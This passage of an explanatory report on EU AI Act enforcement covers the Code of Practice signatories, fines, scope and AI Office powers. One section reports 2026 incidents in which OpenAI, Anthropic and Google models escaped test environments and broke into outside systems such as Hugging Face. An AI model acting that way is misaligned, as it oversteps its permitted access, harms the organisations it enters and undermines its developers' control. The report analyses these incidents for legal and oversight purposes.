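The list of signatories has become shorter. The European Commission named 26 full signatories at the start of August 2025 and 28 in April 2026, after the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the French software company LINAGORA had joined. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, AI Studio Delta had joined and eight little-known companies, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer listed. The Commission does not appear to have explained why. The companies may have withdrawn, which signatories can do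 at any time, or the Commission may have removed companies that do not develop general-purpose models. All the large developers that signed in 2025 were still listed in September 2026.

No Chinese company appears on any of these versions, and the main Chinese developers do not seem to have explained why.

A company's absence from the list of signatories is not evidence that it breaks the law. Blankvoort and colleagues found training-data summaries from four small developers in January 2026, and only one of those developers, Bria AI, has signed the Code.

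### Why did companies sign or refuse?

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, a day after the Code came out, that it would sign if the Commission and the AI Board found the text adequate. It also complained that regulation had dominated Europe's approach to AI and said it was time to help companies build. Mistral also signed early, although it had joined the call for a two-year pause that same month.

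Anthropic said on 21 July that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It noted that the required safety frameworks built on practices such as its own scaling policy, and it wanted the rules to stay flexible as the technology changed. A company that already has such a policy gives up less by signing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign after reading the documents, and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.

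Google had more reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced on 30 July that the company would sign, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. He objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. The Act does not require official approval before release, so he was presumably referring to the time that assessments and paperwork take.

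xAI said on 31 July that it supported AI safety and would therefore sign the Safety and Security chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation and the copyright measures as overreach. Its partial signature does not release it from the copyright duty in Article 53.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He predicted that the Code would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

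When the Commission published the first list of signatories, Kroet (2025) reported that companies joining the Code would still have to comply with the Act from the following day. Meta had to comply from the same day despite objecting to the Code, which it feared would expand its duties under the Act.

### What can a signatory rely on?

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose, although CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* notes that the Code remains non-binding. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so they know roughly what the AI Office will check.

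However, according to Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Only harmonised standards can do that. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and they take legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to them in the Official Journal. If a toymaker follows harmonised standards on flammability and small parts, for example, the authorities presume that its toys meet the legal requirements those standards cover, unless evidence shows otherwise.

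Suppose the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model has encrypted its weights, checked its staff and limited access as the Code requires. A thief still copies the weights through a flaw in a contractor's software. The AI Office then asks whether the developer's security was "adequate", as Article 55 requires.

If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on protecting model weights, the Office would have to presume that the developer had met this duty, as far as the standard covered it. The Office would need strong enough evidence to overturn that presumption before it could find an infringement. Because the developer followed the Code instead, it can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Office can weigh that against the theft and everything else it knows. The Office could decide that a developer of such a capable model should have checked its contractors more carefully, even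 if it had followed every measure in the Code.

The developer cannot yet take the safer route of following a harmonised standard, because none exists for general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested one when it approved the Code, and there is no sign that it has since. The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems that also fall under product-safety laws, but not for general-purpose models. Standards for high-risk systems are already late, so a standard for models could be years away.

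The Code is meant to fill the gap, and under Article 53(4) providers can rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, the AI Office must also find a standard suitable before the standard creates a presumption of conformity. A signatory would then presumably have to switch to the standard or justify its existing measures in another way.

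### What must other companies do instead?

A provider that neither adheres to the Code nor follows a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Commission expects such providers to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code.

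Suppose a non-signatory uses only its own staff to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. A signatory would normally need outside evaluators as well. The company could point out this difference and argue that its method is just as reliable, for example because its testers work separately from the product team and a university laboratory has repeated some of their experiments. The Commission could accept this argument, reject it or ask for more evidence.

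The Act does not mention gap analyses, so a company that does not sign the Code could present its case differently. It could also adopt many of the Code's measures without signing, which would make a gap analysis easy to write. It would avoid a public commitment, but it would have to explain choices that the AI Office could otherwise look up in the Code.

Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information, and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate their models, throughout each model's life. The Commission says it will know less about how these companies comply and will need more detail, including about changes to their models. This is reasonable, but the extra requests also mean more work for a company's engineers and lawyers, which gives companies a practical reason to sign.

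xAI is in both positions. It can use the Code to show that it manages systemic risks, but it has to justify its documentation and copyright policy by other means. Article 56 explicitly provides only for the opposite case, in which a company without systemic-risk models leaves out the safety commitments. The Commission has accepted xAI's choice anyway.

Signatories can also discuss the Code's meaning in the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs it, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The taskforce is supposed to help companies apply the Code consistently, and its rules of procedure and list of members are public. If the Office settles the meaning of a vague commitment there, it will probably use the same reading when it examines a non-signatory's gap analysis. Meta could then be assessed against an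 interpretation that its competitors had discussed with the Office.

### Fines and the lenient first year

The Commission can still fine signatories. The maximum for any provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land reported. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion. According to Orrick, the Commission may treat adherence to the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets the amount. The Guidelines do not commit the Commission to a particular reduction.

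The Code "does not impose obligations", as the European Commission puts it, so breaking a commitment does not automatically infringe the Act. If a signatory sent its Model Report a month late, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act, for instance by failing to assess its risks properly. But the company could no longer cite full adherence to the Code in its defence, and would have to convince the Office that it complied with the Act, as a non-signatory would.

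The Commission promised that, for the first year, the AI Office would assume signatories were acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. The Office would not accuse them of violating the Act and would work with them towards full compliance. The Commission's separate FAQ on signing said more cautiously that the Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It gave the security measures as an example of what takes time to introduce.

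This promise protected signatories less than it seems to, because the Commission could not fine anyone before 2 August 2026. It mainly let signatories admit that their work was unfinished without expecting the AI Office to hold this against them later. The Commission has said that it will enforce full compliance with fines from that date, and it offers signatories no further grace period.

### Can the Commission make the Code binding?

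The AI Omnibus abolished the Commission's power to give the Code "general validity", and there is no sign that the Commission ever used it. The Act never explained what general validity would have meant for a company that refused to sign. The company might have had to show compliance through the Code alone, or the Code might simply have become available to everyone.

Article 56(9) still gives the Commission a related power. If a code is not ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission may write "common rules" for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A committee of national representatives votes on these rules, which would apply to providers whether or not they had signed the Code.

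It is unclear whether the Commission could still use this power. The Code was finished in time, and the Commission found it adequate. The deadline in Article 56(9) seems to apply only to finishing a code, so the Commission could change its mind about adequacy later. Recital 117 instead ties both completion and adequacy to when the Act starts to apply. The article carries more weight than the recital, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives. But the Commission would first have to declare the Code inadequate after encouraging more than 20 companies to sign it.

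### Is the Code voluntary only in name?

In a discussion published by Tech Policy Press, one speaker argued that the Commission was in effect sorting companies into a "good guys list" and a "bad guys list". On this view, a company that refuses to sign makes itself a target, so its choice is not really free.

The Code contains measures that Articles 53 and 55 do not mention, such as a complaints procedure for rightsholders and free access for independent researchers. If a company that has not signed must explain every difference between its practice and the Code, these measures may become the normal standard for it too, even though the Commission can say that they do not bind it.

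Meta's complaint about scope therefore has some merit, and legal critics raised a similar one before the text was final. An article in Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft went beyond the duties in the Act and that the Commission would exceed its implementing powers if it approved the draft unchanged. The drafters then revised the text considerably, and the Commission no longer has the power to give it general validity, so the criticism applies less to the current Code.

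Companies face pressure to sign the Code but are not obliged to. Meta has declined to sign for more than a year, and xAI signed only one of the three chapters. A non-signatory that disagrees with a measure can defend a different one, and the Commission cannot fine it simply for departing from the Code. Signatories can still be investigated. Punto Informatico reported in October 2026 that the Commission had opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both signed.

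Critics can also argue the opposite, that the Code is too weak to bind anyone. The AI Office plans to review the text at least every two years, but companies can leave at any time or decline to sign a revised version, so stricter measures would cover only those that accepted them. Signatories also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as described in the section on systemic-risk duties.

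This complaint is right about the Code, but the Act still requires a company that withdraws its signature to assess and reduce systemic risks. The company then also has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. Signatories' freedom to set their own risk limits is a more serious problem, because a signatory can keep every commitment while accepting a level of risk that many people would reject. The Commission could object under Article 55, but it would be challenging a company that had followed a text the Commission itself called adequate.

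For Meta and other non-signatories, the consequences of refusing to sign depend mainly on how closely the AI Office examines them. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, wrote a week after the Code's publication that its success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. If the Office's small evaluation unit is too busy to ask non-signatories the extra questions the Commission has threatened, those companies will lose little by not signing.

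## Do the rules reach foreign companies and models that have not been released?

Chapter V applies to any company, wherever it is based, once it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Because the duties depend on placing a model on the market, it is hard to say what the law requires of a company that is still testing a model or uses it only in-house. This question became urgent in the summer of 2026, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems.

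### When does a foreign company come under the rules?

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 2(1)(a) covers every provider that places a model on the EU market, whether the provider is based in the EU or in a "third country". A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity".

A company can enter the EU market through any of the routes described earlier, such as a download, a programming interface or, under Recital 97, its own chatbot. According to Freshfields, supplying a physical copy or copying the model onto a customer's own servers also counts. A Korean company that uploads a model to a public repository as part of its business has entered the EU market if Europeans can download it, even if the company sends no one to Europe.

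A developer can avoid this by excluding the EU, but the Guidelines may then shift its duties to somebody else. Suppose an American developer clearly bars anyone from distributing or using its model in the EU, and the recruitment agency from the earlier example builds its ranking tool on the model anyway. The Commission would treat the agency as the model's provider, and the agency would have to summarise training data it had never seen, which it could hardly do without the developer's help.

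### The authorised representative

Before a provider from outside the EU releases a model there, Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. This is a person or company, which can be the provider's own subsidiary, with a written mandate to deal with the authorities. The representative must:

- check that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55;
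- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, if the Office makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities when they take action over the model.

Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* is optimistic in describing the purpose of appointing a representative as ensuring compliance, because a representative in Dublin can do little to change how a laboratory in California trains its models. But the representative must end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. This would alert the Office to a possible breach that the provider might not have reported.

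The fines in Article 101 apply to providers, not their representatives, so the Commission could struggle to collect one from a company with no assets in Europe.

### Have the model rules kept products out of Europe?

Some companies have delayed AI products in the EU or withheld them, often blaming regulation. Several laws could have caused this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how companies use personal data, the Digital Markets Act makes large platforms open some of their technology to competitors, and American export limits can stop a US company from supplying a model abroad.

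| Product | What happened | Stated reason | Law mainly at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 multimodal models, September 2024 | Meta did not license them to developers in the EU | Unpredictable regulation | Data protection |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta did not license it to developers in the EU | Uncertainty about the AI Act | Unclear |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI launched it later in the EU and some neighbouring countries | More work needed to enable access | Unclear |
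| Live Translation on AirPods, September 2025 | Apple launched it about three months later in the EU | Duty to make features work with other companies' devices | Digital Markets Act |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic offered it only to selected partners worldwide | Danger of misuse | No EU law; US export limits may have affected European testing |

In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would keep its next Llama models, which could process images as well as text, out of the EU. According to Axios, Meta was worried about data protection, not the AI Act. A month earlier, the Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

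Meta's EU releases support this explanation. Meta offered Europeans its text model with 405 billion parameters, whose training compute was nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk, but withheld multimodal models with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. If Meta had been trying to avoid the Act's heavier duties, it would have made more sense to withhold the large text model and release the smaller multimodal ones.

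Llama 4 is better evidence against the model rules, because Meta cited the AI Act. However, the duties for providers began four months after its release, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The licence keeps European developers from building on Llama 4 but lets European end users use products that contain it. If an American company sells them such a product, the model reaches the EU market. Meta has not clearly excluded that use, so it is probably still the provider and subject to the Act.

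The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks in a web browser, was initially unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The AI Act does not apply in Switzerland, so it cannot directly explain the delay there. However, a company may treat neighbouring countries as one region when planning a launch.

Apple gave a more specific reason. It said it needed time to open Live Translation to other companies' devices, as the Digital Markets Act required, without exposing users' conversations. That dispute is about competition and privacy, and it would have arisen even without Chapter V.

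Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos everywhere because it feared misuse, so the restrictions had little to do with Europe. Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU* points out that guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests the same kind of precautions, such as staged access and vetted users. A company that wanted to release a dangerous model carefully might therefore take much the same precautions with or without the Act.

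ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests the most important models itself, but it had to wait months for access because the United States briefly stopped exports, according to ZDFheute's German news report *KI-Modelle außer Kontrolle?*. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again. ZDFheute does not name the models, though Mythos would be an obvious one to test. The EU could not have prevented this delay in safety testing by relaxing its own rules.

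None of these cases shows that a company withheld a model because of Article 53 or 55. The rules may still deter some developers, since a small one could keep a model out of Europe without saying why. But a large company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it for a delay, and outsiders can rarely check a claim of "regulatory uncertainty".

### What happened during the tests in 2026?

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the agent ran on two OpenAI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

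On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later sent both companies formal requests for information.

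There were other cases. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Punto Informatico reported that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent organisations that evaluate models when she addressed the Scientific Panel in October.

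The companies did not intend to release the models into these systems. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), this raises the legal question of whether the Act covers rogue models that escape the testing environment.

### The exemption for testing before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a company releases a model. This lets developers experiment without treating every unfinished model as a product. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

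The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside the laboratory. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that these trials involve human participants and prior approval by the authorities, and that they are meant to gather data and check that a system meets the rules. The detailed procedure in Article 60 is for high-risk systems, not models. A model accidentally hacking into a real company does not fit the description of a planned trial well, even though it happens in the real world. If courts read the phrase narrowly, a company that carefully arranges a trial with volunteers could face more rules under the Act than one that lets a model escape.

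The Article 2(8) exemption also ends once a company places a model on the market, so it does not cover later tests of that model. Whether it covers a particular incident therefore depends partly on whether the model was already on the EU market at the time.

### Do the duties begin before release?

According to Soares, the Commission told Tech Policy Press that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Guidelines are consistent with this, and Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that they count all later development and use as part of the model's lifecycle.

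Several provisions support the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release and use. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which can happen before training starts. These provisions would make little sense if the rules did not apply before release. The Code's commitments on the safety framework, tests during training and security measures for the weights also start before release.

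However, Article 3(3) defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the obligations for model providers "should apply once" the models are on the market. A company therefore seems unlikely to have a provider's duties for a model it has never offered to anyone.

The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example notifies the Commission in March 2027 and plans a release on 5 October. Suppose the model escapes from a test in August and gets into the network of a hospital in Lyon. If the developer still releases the model in October, it becomes the provider, and the AI Office can ask how it managed the risks during development. If it responsibly cancels the release, it can argue that it never became the model's provider, which would give it a better legal defence than if it had released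 the model.

A court could avoid this result by deciding that a company takes on the risk duties when it begins developing a model for the EU market. That would respect the purpose of the early notification, but it would stretch the definition of a provider. It would also not cover models the company never meant to release in Europe.

The Commission has a better argument if the escaped model is related to one already on sale. Under the Guidelines, a model normally remains the same model when its developer trains it further. An experimental version could therefore count as part of a model that has been on the market for months, and the exemption for tests before release would not apply. In the Hugging Face case, this argument fails if OpenAI trained its internal research model from scratch.

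### The Commission's view and its critics

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said in October 2026 that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that the duties apply from the start of training. It also departs from the definition of placing on the market, because a developer whose model breaks into a company's servers has not supplied the model to that company in the course of business. The official's wording is closer to the definition of systemic risk, which includes a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition helps determine what a provider must assess, not who is a provider.

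The official's view does fit the purpose of the Act. Companies must address systemic risks that include loss of control, and a model escaping from its developer is an example. Legislators can hardly have meant the research exemption to protect experiments on other people's computers. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about the RubyGems incident. This implies that the Commission already thinks the rules cover some incidents during testing.

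Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Tech Policy Press that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they never released it.

The lawyers who defend the exemption have the better case, on the wording alone, for a model that is entirely new and unreleased, but the Commission's position is more convincing for a model that shares its basic training with one on the market. No court has decided either point, and Punto Informatico notes that the official's broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

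Even if the Commission wins that argument, its power to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market has no effect on a model that is not on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Tech Policy Press that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He thinks regulators should clarify what safeguards they can require, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

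### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a powerful model for years without selling it. Apollo Research is especially concerned about models that do AI research on their own (*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, 2025). A developer could use one to design a more capable successor, and outsiders might not learn of either model until the second was finished.

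Recital 97 exempts a model from the duties if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. The European Commission therefore counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market. Suppose a consultancy trains its own model and uses it to write every report it sells to French clients. The duties for model providers apply because the consultancy could not provide its service without the model, even though the clients never use it themselves. The duties would also apply to an employer that used its own model to decide which staff in Germany to dismiss, because the decisions affect their rights.

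The internal-use exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which Recital 97 says should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. In 2024 answers, the European Commission listed the absence of systemic risk as a separate condition for the exemption. On this reading, a company that uses such a model in-house could come under Article 55 even if that use is not essential to any product.

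But the recital is not enough to settle the question. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place models on the market, but it mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. That phrase includes a company's own use in the EU, and the Act's definition of it is also limited to systems. A developer could therefore argue that internal use alone does not bring a model under the model rules.

Apollo Research answers this objection by arguing that a company rarely uses a model's weights on their own. It connects the model to an interface and gives it tools and permissions, which turns it into a system. If the company then puts that system into service for its own use, Recital 97 treats the model inside it as being on the market. Apollo Research finds this reading more persuasive than the objection, but still considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal models. It also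 accepts that training and testing a model before anyone starts using it do not by themselves trigger the Act, which is a narrower view than the Commission's.

The Code requires signatories to finish their full risk assessment and give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. If Apollo Research is right that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a developer would have to do both before its own engineers in the EU began to use the model for their work. If internal use does not count, a model that the company never releases may never need a Model Report.

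Another gap concerns models used only outside the EU. The definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use "in the Union", so an American developer whose staff use an unreleased model only in California would fall outside it. Apollo Research suggests that the Act might still apply if the developer sent the system's output to employees in Europe, because Article 2(1)(c) covers systems whose output people use in the EU. But that provision has no equivalent for models, so it might bring the company under the Act without making it subject to Article 55.

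### What counts as scientific research?

Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Unlike the exemption for testing, this one does not end when a model is released. A developer might try to use it for an internal research model.

The Act does not define scientific research. Apollo Research compares the exemption for scientific research with the EU's rules on chemicals, which separate small experiments under controlled conditions from research meant to improve a product. By that standard, the exemption would cover a model that a laboratory builds only to study how neural networks work, or one that simulates how a fruit fly walks. It would not cover a model that writes code for the next commercial chatbot, even if only the company's researchers use it.

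The Commission could choose a more generous definition, and companies have good reason to ask for one. AI developers publish scientific papers and sell products based on the same work, so it is often hard to separate research from commercial work. Even so, the word "sole" makes it difficult to exempt a company's general research assistant.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their models or code alongside a paper may still be liable under the Act. An academic who openly shares an experimental model could therefore have to consider the rules more carefully than a company that keeps a much more capable model private.

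### Can other laws fill the gap?

The victims of an escaped model may have to rely on other laws, which also have problems. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for damage from defective products, but Gori notes that a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to show when a model did something its developer did not ask for.

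ZDFheute reports that four members of the European Parliament from different political groups, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, have asked the Commission for an AI liability law to protect people and European companies. Such a law could make a developer pay for damage caused during a test. Unlike Article 55, it would not by itself require the developer to show a regulator its safeguards beforehand.

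## How are the rules enforced, and what has the AI Office done so far?

The Commission can demand information from a model provider, test its model, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines. In the first four months after these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, it appears to have used only the power to demand information. The AI Office requested information from dozens of companies in August, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests. There is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under its new powers, ordered a company to change one, or opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

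Only the Commission can use these powers, so Article 88 lets a national authority ask the Commission to use them when the authority needs help with its own work, such as checking the recruitment agency's ranking tool.

### Dialogue and requests for information

Shortly before August, the European Commission said that its technical compliance dialogues with providers would continue and, "if anything, intensify". The Act also lets the Office open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures, but a company cannot insist on one.

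The European Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers can answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

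### Testing a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations, after consulting the AI Board. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of a model classified as having such risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

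*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how such an evaluation works. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can specify how fast the connection must be, so that a company cannot obstruct the tests with a very slow one. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do, because a company could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

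The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When assessing their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. These links do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably necessary because qualified evaluators are scarce.

### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* contains three kinds of corrective measure. The Commission can request that a provider:

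- take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training data and the authorised representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The article calls these "requests", but a provider that refuses one can be liable for a fine.

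The first measure does not mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If the AI Office learned that the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model protected its weights badly, it could not use the first measure to order better security, and it would have to evaluate the model before using the second. The third has no such condition, so on the wording alone the Commission could order a withdrawal more quickly than it could order better security. A court would probably expect it to try something milder first. The Commission could also seek a fine for the breach of Article 55 without ordering any measure.

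A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the commitments address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a temporary block on a model's release, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence of an infringement. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the regulation's legal basis, Articles 92 and 101, provides for the Commission to set out procedures but does not mention interim measures.

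### How large can a fine be?

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

- broke the Act's rules for models;
- failed to answer a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
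- failed to carry out a corrective measure;
- refused access for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% limit to all four cases.

Suppose the AI Office asks the developer for every outside evaluation of its model, and the developer deliberately leaves out a report that found serious weaknesses. The developer's turnover in the preceding year was €20 billion, so the maximum fine is:

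3% x €20 billion = €600 million

The Commission would then choose an amount up to that limit, considering the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments under the Code. If it chose a tenth of the maximum, the developer would pay €60 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

The limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. A start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million could therefore in theory face a fine larger than its turnover for the year. Article 101 has no separate limit for small companies, though it requires fines to be proportionate.

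### What rights does the provider have?

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can then see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file without redactions, but they are not allowed to share the contents with the developer.

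The developer can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

For other measures, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers have the rights set out in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The authority must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the case is too urgent.

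If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the company gave it false or incomplete information or broke a binding commitment, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

Separate rules for proceedings about AI systems were still in draft in November. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* called for better protection of people who give the Commission information.

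### Who can alert the AI Office?

The Scientific Panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to explain the facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 experts, must support it. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. There is no sign that the panel has issued an alert.

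Other people have different channels, depending on who they are:

| Who | What they can report | Can they be anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream providers | Breaches by the provider of a model they build on | No |
| People who work with a provider of models or systems | Possible violations of the Act | Yes |
| Anyone else, including companies | Breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Not specified |

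If a complaint from the recruitment agency led to proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the agency's views before closing them. A job applicant could complain about a chatbot that the AI Office supervises, but the public complaint tool does not cover the model behind it. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises confidentiality for all three channels.

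### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent two broad sets of requests. One went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on a Euractiv report, explains that the Office asked:

- how the companies protect their models and buildings, and how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model;
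- what access they give to outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of their models after release.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said not every provider received these questions, because the Office had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

The other set of requests went to the more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries. According to Mondaq, these companies had also not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues. Both sets therefore reward companies that talk to the Office voluntarily, which is a sensible way to use a small staff. But the dialogues are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that avoided a formal request had given satisfactory answers.

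The Commission did not initially name any recipients. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung (2026) published a report by the German news agency dpa in which Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic. She added that several Chinese companies, not named in the report, had also received binding demands for information. The Commission has thus applied the Act to companies outside Europe, although it is unclear whether the Chinese companies have replied.

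Sources disagree about when the requests went out. Mätzler gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right for the first requests, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

The August requests were binding, but their title has also caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer, and must answer only a request made by formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. Under that article, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. A company that failed to reply might still argue that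 the title had misled it and that it was not negligent.

### The questions of November 2026

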